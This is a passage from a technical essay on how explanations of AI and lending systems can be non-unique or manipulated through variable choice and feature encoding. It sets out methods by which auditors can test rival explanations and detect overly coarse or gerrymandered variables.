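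Changes to training helped only a little. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of labellings from 107,000 to 285,000. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

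### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues discuss one possible reply, that an explanation does not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. They mention a dispute about DAS, the method that learns where in the network a variable is. Critics argued that its interventions can work through dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders answered, in part, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control what the network does.

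This answer is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a model's output and could use either of two explanations to do it. It does not help the auditor of the lending system, because "qualifies for a loan" predicts every decision and offers a way to control it but hides the one fact the auditor wants. Prediction and control are enough only when the explanations that pass agree on what the user needs to know.

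Another idea is to choose the simplest explanation that passes. Méloux and colleagues doubt this would work, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one more node, and simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. In the lending example it would make things worse, because the explanation that hides the postcode has the simplest rule, Y = M.

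They find stricter standards more promising. Causal abstraction theory, for example, can require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. They also suggest judging explanations by several criteria at once. But they are not sure that a unique explanation can always be found. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

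Méloux and colleagues experimented on toy networks, so the problem might disappear in large language models. They reply that anyone who expects this should show why it would happen. Later studies have looked for rival explanations in language models and found many.

### Rivals in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections and both scored 100%, but they shared only 96 connections. Over 20 such searches, accuracy averaged 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared every time.

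Removing either of the first two circuits from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, so these circuits are more than accidents of the search. Accuracy fell even though most of the other circuit was still in place, so the two are not simply independent backups. Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are meaningful and causally relevant, but that nobody should present one as *the* mechanism.

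Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used interventions closer to those of a causal consistency check. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model should answer "Scar". Copying in the activations of 12 chosen neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is tends to make it answer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons on this and similar questions, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Of the questions where copying all 12 changed the model's preferred answer, 3 of 10 for Qwen3, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma had two non-overlapping subsets that could each change it alone. The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model, and covers only rivals within the 12 chosen neurons.

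Different circuits can also be the same explanation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of words. The circuits' connections differed depending on how common the words were, but circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words also left the behaviour intact. The same tests detected a difference in small networks trained to follow two separate rules. Counting circuits by their connections would therefore overstate the number of rival explanations.

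### When the explainer chooses how to encode the inputs

The same freedom exists in *feature attribution*, which gives each input a score for its contribution to a prediction. The most widely used method, SHAP, computes these scores by revealing the inputs one at a time, recording how much each changes the expected prediction, and averaging these changes over all possible orders.

In one example, a lending applicant has sufficient income, sufficient savings and the right postcode, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The chance of approval is 0.625 before we know anything about the applicant and 1 once we know everything. SHAP divides the difference of 0.375 into 0.208 for postcode and 0.083 each for income and savings. If the explainer first merges income and savings into a single variable, M, then postcode and M get 0.1875 each. Postcode goes from being the most important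 input to being tied with M, although neither the system nor the applicant has changed and both sets of scores add up correctly.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how much an explainer could alter an explanation by changing how features are represented. They imagine a lender that wrongly rejects a 30-year-old and worries about a lawsuit for age discrimination. The lender keeps the same model but computes the explanation with ages grouped into "below 50" and "50 and above". An age of 30 no longer stands out, so age appears less important.

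The researchers reproduced this effect with census data from Virginia and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age had a weight of 0.99 and was the most important input. They then divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median of its range. The model did not change, but the weight of age fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth.

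Hwang and colleagues also had an optimiser choose the boundaries between age groups to make age look as unimportant as possible. The explanations had to keep a certain *fidelity*, the share of people for whom the scores still add up to the model's original decision. In these experiments, which they describe as keeping the model fixed, the optimiser usually hid age better than equal-width ranges did. Fidelity was 89% to 95% on the income data and 94% to 97% on public health insurance data. Race was even easier to hide. Merging White and Black people into one category and everyone else into another brought race's importance close to zero on the insurance data, with 98% fidelity. In separate experiments, they retrained the model on each new encoding, and age moved by up to 20 places in the ranking. Those shifts are harder to interpret because the model changed along with the explanation.

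Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) had already warned about this kind of freedom in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They distinguished cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue, where the party giving the explanation has a stake in it. With a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if…" for each person. In a toy example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone instead of only their own group moved almost all the importance in that person's SHAP scores from one input to the other.

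Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner usually cannot show that the bank chose the wrong explanation. They advise examiners who can query a model to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly.

None of these results comes from a causal consistency check, which would intervene on a model's internal variables and compare the outcome with a simpler model's predictions. SHAP only varies the model's inputs, so the percentages don't measure how often a wrong causal explanation would pass. In both settings, though, one unchanged system has several explanations that meet the accuracy standard, and whoever chooses the encoding can choose among them. The advice to examiners applies here too. An auditor who can change an applicant's postcode and watch the decision does not need to trust the lender's variables.

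### Running the same check on rivals

A checker can measure the explainer's freedom to choose variables by running the same check on rival explanations and counting how many pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for testing every finding against explicit alternative hypotheses about the computation. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

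The checker first decides which rivals to include. For a small system, the checker can list them all, as in the lending example. For a large one, the pool might contain every high-level model up to a certain size that gives the right outputs, paired with each location the rules allow for its variables. The pool should include explanations that would answer the auditor's question differently, because those are the ones a pass should rule out.

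Random rivals are usually too easy to beat. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, so there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city. A checker should therefore sample some rivals at random and search for others with the same optimiser and computing budget as the explainer. The overlap penalty of Chen and colleagues is one way to keep this search from returning the same explanation repeatedly.

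The checker should then test each rival with the same interventions, pass mark and unseen test cases as the original. If the checker samples 300 rivals at random and none passes, the pass rate in that pool is probably below 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). This figure doesn't cover rivals outside the pool, or measure how easily a determined search could find one of the few that pass. Repeating the exercise on resampled data is also useful. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits, and they recommend reporting this instability routinely.

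Before counting the rivals that pass, the checker should merge duplicates. This is easy when two explanations differ only in which value they call 0 and which 1. For harder cases, Sun and Toneva propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They built 100 networks for each of six ways to check whether a list is a permutation, and compared the networks' internal representations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four methods based on sorting had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and 0.01 to the two based on counting. Their procedure compares networks, so a checker with two explanations of a single network would first have to build networks that implement each.

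The remaining step is to check whether the explanations that pass agree with each other. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, shows how this can be done, using GPT-2 and the same sentence-completion task as Chen and colleagues. Mahale listed 18,480 combinations of analysis settings, all from published software. One of the seven objectives for finding circuits crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations that ran. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, saying which layers produce the behaviour and how widely the computation is spread. Of the 7,561 analyses that produced a statement, 41.1% produced the most common one, which attributed the behaviour to early layers, and 28.5% produced the next most common, which attributed it to late layers. Two analyses picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time.

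Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a preset share of analyses, such as 80%, agree on it. This rule is useful because a regulator can apply it without deciding which settings are correct. But the 73.2% probably overstates the problem. About a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing between two names, so no sensible check would pass them. Comparing only circuits of equal size reduced the disagreement to 27%, against 42% for random circuits. A checker should therefore test the rivals first and measure agreement only among those that pass. Mahale's figures also come from only one model and one task.

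The published result should include the explainer's score, the size of the pool, how the checker chose the pool, how many rivals passed, how many of those were distinct, and how many gave the same answer to the question. For the lending system, it would include 304 candidates, 4 passes, 2 distinct explanations, and no agreement about postcode.

When the surviving explanations disagree, the checker can look for an intervention that separates them. One such intervention starts with an applicant who has the right postcode but no income or savings, and sets only the postcode to 0. The system then refuses the loan. The explanation with M = (A and B) predicts this because it keeps postcode as its own variable. When M is "qualifies for a loan", setting the postcode to 0 leaves M free to be 0 or 1, so the derived intervention map treats this as no intervention and the explanation still predicts approval.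 With this test added, only one distinct explanation in the pool passes.

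## Recognising variables that are too coarse

The variable "qualifies for a loan" fails when the checker changes only the postcode, but a checker who did not suspect the postcode might never run that test. A better method would recognise an overly coarse variable without requiring the checker to know in advance what it hides. Philosophers of science have sought a rule for this since the 1990s, to explain why some simplifications improve an explanation and others make it uninformative. When we apply their rules to the lending system, each one either permits the misleading explanation or also counts against the honest one. The rules become useful once the checker has specified which question the explanation must answer.

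### A variable that absorbs the postcode

The misleading variable C equals (A and B) or Z, where A is income, B is savings and Z is the favoured postcode. The explanation has a single equation, Y = C. C's cell contains all three inputs, so an intervention on the whole cell sets A, B and Z together. For any values a, b and z the checker chooses, the system's decision and C both equal (a and b) or z, so the explanation is right in all eight cases. The explanation puts the lending rule in the state map instead of the equation, where a reader would see it.

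We can measure how much C throws away by its *entropy*, the average amount of information in a variable's value:

$$H(V) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Here p(v) is the share of cases in which V has the value v. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the three inputs contain 3 bits. C equals 1 for five of the eight kinds, so it contains 0.954 bits. The honest explanation uses M = (A and B), with 0.811 bits, and keeps Z, with 1 bit, for a total of 1.811 bits. Both explanations get a perfect score on whole-cell interventions, so the score does not reflect this difference in information.

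Intervening on parts of a cell does not solve the problem, because the check then rejects the honestly chosen M as well as C. C fails because, under Beckers and Halpern's induced map, setting A to 1 counts as doing nothing to C, even though it changes C from 0 to 1 for some applicants. M fails for the same reason.

Of the 18 interventions that set one or two of the three inputs, the explanation with C makes a wrong prediction for at least one kind of applicant in 10, and the honest explanation does so in 6. All 6 of the honest explanation's failures come from setting income or savings to 1 while leaving the other alone. Setting only the postcode to 0 makes the explanation with C wrong about three of the eight kinds of applicant. Setting it to 1 instead causes no errors, because that always makes C equal to 1 and so counts as setting C. A lender who could choose which postcode value to test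 would therefore choose 1.

Both explanations pass a rule that tests only whole cells and fail one that tests every part of every cell. To tell them apart, we have to ask whether the failed interventions matter to the person using the explanation. The auditor wants to know about postcode, so C is too coarse but M is not. For an applicant who has savings and wants to know whether a higher income would help, M is too coarse as well.

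### Why the usual standards favour coarse variables

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that the standards philosophers have proposed for good explanations do not exclude variables like C. She criticises *interventionism*, the view that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Interventionists accept anything that can take at least two values as a variable. Franklin-Hall thinks this is so permissive that their standards favour explanations no scientist would give.

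Her main example is a pigeon that pecks at anything red and nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Most people would say that the target's redness explains the peck better than its scarlet shade does, since any other red would have had the same effect. Stephen Yablo, who invented the example, explained this preference by *proportionality*, the idea that a cause should include enough detail to account for its effect and no more. In James Woodward's 2010 version, the explanation must be accurate about when each value of the effect occurs, and every change in the cause must go with a change in the effect.

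Suppose someone explains the peck with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan would have prevented the peck, so the values of the cause match those of the effect one to one. The same is true of red and non-red, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer either variable. Franklin-Hall points out that an explainer can use this trick for any event by pairing the exact state that preceded it with any equally exact state that would have led to a different outcome.

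The scarlet-cyan variable leaves out most colours, so a defender of proportionality could also require *exhaustivity*, meaning that the variable's values must cover all the circumstances that could produce the effect or its absence. Red/non-red is then a better variable than scarlet/cyan. But real effects usually have many possible causes. Suppose this pigeon also pecks when someone offers it food, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its brain. The variable "red or food or tickling or brain stimulation" covers more circumstances than red/non-red and still matches pecking one to one, so it is better still. By the same reasoning, an ecologist could not explain a shortage of rabbits by an increase in foxes. The best explanation would be that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. Franklin-Hall says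 that explanations this abstract cause "explanatory hypoxia".

A third standard, *stability*, seems to favour less general variables. A causal relationship is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. Red makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light and the nerves from its eyes are intact. The long variable depends on those conditions and on the ones that food, tickling and stimulation require, so it is less stable than red/non-red. If we weighed stability against exhaustivity, a moderately general explanation might be best.

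Franklin-Hall responds by building the background conditions into the variable. Its first value becomes "red and enough light and intact nerves, or food and enough moving air to carry the smell, or…", with each cause listed alongside the conditions it needs. The new variable matches pecking one to one, covers every circumstance and depends on no background conditions. It meets all three standards perfectly, leaving no trade-offs to weigh, yet it explains almost nothing about why the pigeon pecked.

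C is the same kind of variable. Income leads to approval only if the applicant also has savings, and C includes both that condition and the other route to approval, the postcode. C matches the decision one to one, covers all eight kinds of applicant and needs no background conditions. M matches the decision only for applicants outside the favoured postcode, so by these standards C is the better variable. The consistency check also favours C, because Beckers and Halpern's state map must give every low-level state a value, which rules out variables like scarlet/cyan but not variables like C.

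### Lumping together things that can change separately

Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need some further limit on variables, such as a requirement that they represent natural properties. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionism already has the limit it needs, because its goal is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. The red explanation includes everything in the scarlet-cyan one, since changing the target to cyan is one way of making it non-red, and it also covers every other colour. The explanation using the long variable implies that the pigeon would not have pecked if there had been no red, food, tickling or stimulation, but unlike the red explanation, it does not imply that changing the colour alone would have been enough to prevent the pecking.

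According to Blanchard, an intervention has to control a variable completely. Changing the colour is therefore not an intervention on the long variable, because it does not control whether someone feeds the pigeon. This holds even though nobody was feeding or tickling the pigeon, so changing the colour would also have changed the long variable. The induced map treats the postcode the same way, since setting it to 0 leaves the value of C open and so does not count as setting C.

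Blanchard therefore distinguishes two ways of covering more circumstances. Other colours are alternatives to scarlet and cyan, because a target cannot be two colours at once, and including them improves an explanation. Food and tickling are separate circumstances that can occur together with red, and adding them to red does not improve an explanation. Blanchard also proposes a principle called *specificity*, which applies when a variable equals 1 whenever at least one of several conditions holds. If changing only one of those conditions would have changed the outcome, a good explanation should name that condition.

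For most approved applicants, specificity correctly ranks the more specific explanation above C. Three of the five kinds have the favoured postcode but lack income, savings or both, so only the postcode made the difference. A fourth has income and savings but not the favoured postcode, so only M made the difference.

The fifth kind of approved applicant has everything, so changing M or the postcode alone would not affect the decision. Blanchard deals with such cases by asking what would have happened if the other cause had been absent. By that test, M and the postcode both make a difference, and the principle as worded no longer ranks either above C. The principle also does not separate the postcode from the rest when the lender refuses someone, because it applies when any one of several conditions would be enough for the outcome, and a refusal requires both the wrong postcode and a lack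 of income or savings.

Specificity also counts against M. If an applicant with savings but no income is refused, M = 0 means that income or savings was missing, but only a change in income would have led to approval. The applicant could fairly complain that M is too vague, though the auditor would have no reason to.

In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) accepts the scarlet-cyan objection and gives up the one-to-one requirement. Under his new version of proportionality, an explanation is better, other things being equal, if it shows more fully how the effect depends on its causes. Extra detail is no longer a fault, so listing every shade and whether it makes the pigeon peck does as well as using red/non-red.

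Woodward objects to the long variable because colour, food and tickling can vary independently, which makes them *distinct* variables. If we draw a separate arrow from each one to pecking, we can predict that blindfolding the pigeon would stop colour from mattering but tickling would still work. We can't predict this from a single arrow from the long variable. Similarly, suppose a regulator bans the use of postcodes in lending. In the honest explanation, Y = M or Z, we can delete Z and predict that the new rule will be Y = M. We can't do this with Y = C, because it has no separate term for Z.

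A lender could reply that the published state map defines C as (A and B) or Z, so the explanation hides nothing. Woodward's account offers an answer, because he counts only the dependence that an explanation displays. Even if the movements of the stock market follow in principle from fundamental physics, saying so does not explain them. The lender's reply has some force when the state map fits on one line, but much less when the map is a matrix with millions of learned entries, as in the Alpaca experiment, because no reader could find a postcode rule there.

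The demand for distinct variables is too strict by itself, because it would also rule out M, which combines income and savings even though they can vary independently. To defend M, we need what Woodward calls *conditional irrelevance*. Low-level details are conditionally irrelevant if they affect the outcome in general but make no further difference once the high-level variables have fixed values. For example, the positions and speeds of gas molecules are almost irrelevant to the gas's large-scale behaviour once we know variables such as its temperature. Similarly, income and savings are irrelevant to the lending decision once we know M and Z, so combining them does no harm.

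C passes this test too. Once C is fixed, further changes in income, savings or postcode don't affect the decision. But Woodward defines conditional irrelevance relative to a particular effect, and the auditor wants to know both the decision and what it would be with a different postcode.

Suppose two applicants both have C = 1, but one has only the favoured postcode and the other has income and savings but the wrong postcode. If we set the postcode to 0 for both, the system refuses the first applicant and still approves the second. We therefore can't predict the decision from C alone, but we can from M and Z, because the decision with the postcode set to 0 always equals M. We can call an explanation too coarse for a question if two low-level states with the same high-level values would give different answers to it.

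By this definition, an explanation can be detailed enough for one question and too coarse for another. *Autonomy generalised* similarly extends Woodward's idea to partial cases, where high-level facts make some low-level details irrelevant but not others. M and Z make the remaining details irrelevant to the postcode question but not to the question of whether a higher income would help.

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, instead defends the older version of proportionality by restricting which variables can compete. A variable must take exactly one of its values in every possibility under consideration. This version of exhaustivity requires a colour variable to cover all the possible colours, but not all the possible causes of pecking. The scarlet/cyan variable therefore fails unless, for example, the target comes from a factory that makes only those two colours.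 McDonald also requires separate variables for things that can occur together.

C's two values, "qualifies" and "does not qualify", meet the basic requirements, since every applicant has exactly one of them. The demand for separate variables counts against both C and M. McDonald's point about possibilities is more useful to a checker. If every applicant in the test lives outside the favoured postcode, and no intervention changes that, then C and M always have the same value and no test can distinguish them. The checker should therefore decide which possibilities the test covers.

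### Different ways of setting the same value

Total cholesterol, the sum of harmful LDL and protective HDL, is too coarse a variable, and a consistency check can detect this. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a trial in which diets keep one group's total cholesterol high and another's at a medium level. The medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. Even if the trial has no confounding or random error, this result does not establish the effect of total cholesterol, because people can reach the same total with different mixes of LDL and HDL. In 2004, Spirtes and Scheines called setting such a total an *ambiguous manipulation*.

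To detect that total cholesterol is too coarse a variable, a checker has to set the same total in more than one way. In a made-up example, a person's risk score is LDL minus HDL, and the person starts with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 50, which gives a total of 170 and a score of 70. Raising the total to 190 through LDL gives a score of 90, while raising it to 190 through HDL gives a score of 50, so no equation that uses only the total can predict both. But if every diet in the trial changes only LDL, the equation "risk = total − 100" fits all the results perfectly.

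Dong emphasises that an intervention can be ambiguous for one effect and clear for another. Total cholesterol might be a good variable for some other health outcome if LDL and HDL affect that outcome equally.

*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* (2024) turns this idea into a rule for choosing variables. A variable has *determinate intervention effects* if setting it to a given value always has the same effect, however one does it. The paper defines a proportional cause as the coarsest variable with this property. Its account builds on *causal feature learning*, a machine learning approach that Chalupka and colleagues developed to find high-level causes in detailed data, such as the red traffic light in an image that makes a self-driving car stop. The approach puts two low-level states in the same group if setting either one gives the same distribution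 of effects:

$$x_1 \sim x_2 \iff p(y \mid do(x_1)) = p(y \mid do(x_2)) \quad \text{for every } y$$

The notation do(x) means setting the system to state x. For the pigeon, if we start with every hue on the colour wheel, the rule sorts the hues into red and non-red. According to the paper, this variable is better than scarlet/cyan because the coarser claim is more informative. If switching between red and non-red always changes whether the pigeon pecks, then switching between scarlet and cyan does too, but the reverse does not follow.

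For the lending system, however, the rule selects C. Five of the eight input states lead to approval and three to refusal, so the rule creates two groups, which are the two values of C. Requiring determinate effects excludes total cholesterol, but when each state has a fixed yes or no outcome, choosing the coarsest remaining variable always produces a copy of the outcome. If our description of the pigeon's situation included food, tickling and brain stimulation, the rule would produce Franklin-Hall's long variable. A lender could defend C by citing the rule and would be applying it correctly.

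The rule gives a better answer if we add the auditor's question to the effect. Grouping applicants by both their actual decision and the decision they would get with the postcode set to 0 produces three groups: two kinds of applicant who qualify through income and savings, three who qualify only through postcode, and three whom the lender refuses. These groups are the coarsest description that answers the auditor's question. They contain 1.561 bits, more than C but less than M and Z together.

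A single variable with these three values would still be hard to check. Setting the postcode to 0 leaves two of the variable's three values possible, so the induced map excludes this intervention from the check. Keeping M and Z as separate variables adds only 0.25 bits and lets the checker test the postcode directly.

### Signs of excessive coarseness

An equation that only copies a variable to the output, such as Y = C, is a warning sign if the state map does all the computation. It is more suspicious if the variable's cell covers most of the system. This is a reason to look inside the cell, but it isn't enough to reject the explanation, because good explanations can also end in a simple step.

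A variable may also be too coarse if one of its values covers several conditions that can occur together and change separately. The variable's name may not reveal this. Franklin-Hall notes that whether a variable counts as an "or" variable depends on the language we use to describe it, and the phrase "qualifies for a loan" contains no "or". Collecting several cases with the same value and finding out how each came to have it is more reliable than going by the name.

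The best evidence that a variable is too coarse comes from trying to split its values. The checker takes two cases that the explanation describes identically, makes the same low-level change to both and compares the outcomes. In the lending system, 13 pairs of applicants have the same value of C, and 6 pairs have the same values of M and Z. The table shows how many of these pairs get different decisions after each change.

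| Change to both applicants | Pairs split, explanation with C (of 13) | Pairs split, explanation with M and Z (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Income set to 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Income set to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Savings set to 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Savings set to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Postcode set to 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Postcode set to 1 | 0 | 0 |

A checker can do this for every input without having to suspect any of them first. This produces a list of what the explanation leaves out, and the auditor can decide which omissions matter. Here the postcode is at the top of the list for C and does not appear for M and Z. The last two rows show why the checker should try each change in both directions.

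The same method works on a neural network. The checker finds two inputs to which the explanation assigns the same values, makes the same edit to both, and sees whether the outputs still agree. To catch variables like total cholesterol, the checker should also set the same high-level value using activations from several source inputs. An average such as interchange intervention accuracy can hide one source that behaves differently from the rest, so it helps to report results separately for each value and type of source.

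### Measuring information loss alongside consistency

The simplest measure of information loss compares the entropy of the high-level variables with that of the full state. C keeps 0.954 of the 3 bits, and M and Z keep 1.811. But an explainer can easily inflate this number. Suppose the application form also records whether it arrived in the morning or the afternoon, with equal probability. An explanation that adds this fact to C keeps 1.954 bits, more than the honest explanation's 1.811, but still omits the postcode.

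A better measure counts only information that helps answer the question. Let Q be the answer and V the explanation's variables. The loss is the *conditional entropy* H(Q | V), the average uncertainty about Q that remains once we know V. The next table gives this loss for three questions, again assuming that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The answer to the question about the decision contains 0.954 bits, and the other two answers contain 0.811 bits each.

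| Variables in the explanation | Bits kept | Lost: what is the decision? | Lost: would changing only the postcode change it? | Lost: would changing only the income change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.954 | 0 | 0.607 | 0.796 |
| Three groups | 1.561 | 0 | 0 | 0.594 |
| M and Z | 1.811 | 0 | 0 | 0.344 |
| A, B and Z | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C loses about three-quarters of the answer to the postcode question. These figures favour the explainer because they assume that the reader knows the lending rule and can work out everything that the value of C implies. A reader who has only the equation Y = C would learn less.

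The loss also depends on how common each kind of applicant is. If only 1% of applicants live in the favoured postcode, and income and savings are as common as before, C's loss on the postcode question falls from 0.607 bits to 0.049. The average loss is small because few approvals now depend on postcode, but C still hides the same rule. It makes sense for an audit to give every kind of applicant equal weight, or to report the split pairs as well.

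*Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a commentary on Woodward's later work, compares choosing coarse variables to lossy compression, in which someone decides that certain information about what makes a difference is insignificant. When an explainer has something to hide, the checker should make that decision. The checker can write down the questions before seeing the explanation and set a limit on how much information can be lost for each one.

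The loss figures cannot replace the consistency score, because an explanation might keep all the relevant information and still have the wrong equations, such as Y = M and Z. An explanation that copies A, B and Z loses no information and passes every test, but it doesn't simplify anything. A reasonable approach is to require a high consistency score and a low loss on the chosen questions, then prefer the explanation that keeps the fewest bits while still allowing the relevant interventions.

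For a neural network, the checker can use a sample of inputs to estimate the information lost. For each input, the checker records the values of the explanation's variables, carries out the intervention that the question specifies, and records the answer. If the variables have only a few possible values, counting the answers for each combination is enough. Otherwise, the checker can train a model to predict the answers from those values. The model's average log loss on new inputs, in bits, estimates an upper limit on the information lost, because a better model might predict the answers more accurately from the same values.

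## Recognising gerrymandered variables

An explainer can mislead people without leaving out any information. Franklin-Hall's long variables lump separate causes together, but a gerrymandered variable can keep every distinction in the system and still mix two causes, so that the effects of one are attributed to the other. Tests for coarse variables check for lost information, so they cannot detect this mixing.

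### Crediting income with the effect of the postcode

Suppose the lender's explanation keeps income (A) and savings (B) but replaces the postcode (Z) with W = A XOR Z, which is 1 when the applicant has either income or the favoured postcode but not both. Since Z = A XOR W, the lending rule becomes

Y = (A and B) or (A XOR W).

This gives the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant. Together, A, B and W preserve all 3 bits of information from the inputs, so the loss is zero for every question. Each kind of applicant has its own combination of values, so there are no pairs for the checker to split.

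The new variable, W, changes what it means to vary income alone. In the original description, savings and postcode stay fixed while income varies. In the new one, savings and W stay fixed, which requires the postcode to change whenever income does.

| Held fixed | Decision without income | Decision with income |
|---|---|---|
| No savings, W = 0 | Refused (Z = 0) | Approved (Z = 1) |
| No savings, W = 1 | Approved (Z = 1) | Refused (Z = 0) |
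| Savings, W = 0 | Refused (Z = 0) | Approved (Z = 1) |
| Savings, W = 1 | Approved (Z = 1) | Approved (Z = 0) |

Income now appears to change the decision in three of the four contexts. With the postcode fixed, it actually changes the decision in one, because it matters only to applicants who have savings and live outside the favoured postcode. W changes the decision in three of the four contexts, as the postcode did, so income looks as influential as W even though it has a third of the postcode's influence.

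This could mislead an applicant who has no income, no savings and the wrong postcode. According to the first row of the table, income would be enough to get the loan. If the applicant finds a job and reapplies, the system will still refuse the loan, because the postcode caused the approval in the table.

The trick becomes visible when we translate the new intervention back into the original variables. This is what "set income to 1 and hold W fixed" does:

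| Applicant before | Applicant after |
|---|---|
| No income, wrong postcode | Income, favoured postcode |
| No income, favoured postcode | Income, wrong postcode |
| Income, either postcode | No change |

This operation flips the postcode of anyone who had no income and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Its effect therefore depends on the applicant's previous state, whereas an ordinary intervention sets the postcode to a fixed value. A checker can look for such operations by writing out every high-level intervention in terms of the system's own variables.

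Whether a consistency check detects W depends on which variables the checker intervenes on. If they are the system's own inputs, W cannot be part of a constructive abstraction, because its cell would have to contain A, which already belongs to the cell for income. The derived intervention map also exposes the problem, because setting income alone counts as setting A and leaving W at its starting value. The explanation then predicts the wrong decision for two of the eight kinds of applicant when income is set to 1, and for four when it is set to 0. The lender could correct these errors by adding an equation that makes W depend on income, but that equation would imply that W normally changes when income does.

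If the rules allow an alignment map, the lender can re-encode the inputs as A, B and W before dividing them into cells. Each variable then has its own cell, and swapping values between applicants gives the predicted result in all 64 pairs. Swapping income changes the decision in 24 of these pairs, compared with 8 when the checker swaps income in the original variables. However, half of the income swaps under the new encoding also change an applicant's postcode.

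### Equivalent sets of variables

The lender could make the same argument in reverse. If we start from income and W, then "set income and hold the postcode fixed" depends on the applicant, because W has to flip for anyone whose income changes. The checker therefore needs a reason to treat the postcode as the original variable and W as the artificial one.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar puzzle in 1955. He called something "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. The definition seems artificial because it mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green".

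*Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2007) studies what happens when a causal model's variables are replaced with a different but equivalent set. In one example, two particles sit on a line, and each stays where it is unless something moves it. Spirtes defines a manipulation of a variable as an action that sets it and leaves the model's other variables alone. Whether an action counts as manipulating a variable therefore depends on which other variables are in the model.

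Suppose the particles are at positions 0 and 4. We can also describe them by their midpoint, 2, and the gap between them, 4. Moving the first particle to position 2 changes only one position, but it changes both the midpoint (to 3) and the gap (to 2). Moving both particles one unit to the right changes both positions, but it changes only the midpoint and leaves the gap the same. Each description makes one of these actions look simple and the other look like a combination of two.

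In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. He takes the result to suggest that there is no single correct set of causal variables, then explores whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose a set.

In the lending system, both considerations support using the postcode. People can get a pay rise without moving house, and the rule is shorter with Z than with W. Simplicity is weak evidence by itself, since it also supported using the uninformative variable "qualifies for a loan". The auditor's question is a better guide, because an acceptable explanation must be able to represent a change in the postcode alone.

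*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves that an explainer can re-encode the contents of each chosen cell in any invertible way, and then reorder the variables, without damaging any constructive abstraction built on those cells. The explainer must also update the record of which variables belong to which concept. Every other invertible re-encoding breaks at least one such abstraction.

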